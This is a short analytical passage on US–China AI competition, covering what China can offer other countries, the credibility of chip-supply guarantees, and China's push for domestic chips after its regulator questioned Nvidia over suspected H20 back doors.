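The Chinese government can offer other countries models, training and cheap infrastructure without much domestic opposition, because these offers win friends and customers and Chinese companies already publish open weights for their own commercial reasons. Advanced chips are harder to offer because Chinese developers need more of them than Huawei can make. The government could sign a supply guarantee more easily than an American president could, since no independent legislature could block it. But the same lack of independent institutions would leave a foreign customer with no Chinese court or parliament to turn to if the government broke the guarantee.

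China would be hard to reassure as a recipient. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any, but officials later discouraged companies from buying several of its products. Chinese leaders want domestic chips partly so that no American decision can stop their AI industry, and recent cut-offs have given them little reason to reconsider. An American promise of continued supply would probably lead China to buy more American chips for a while, but not to slow its efforts to replace them.
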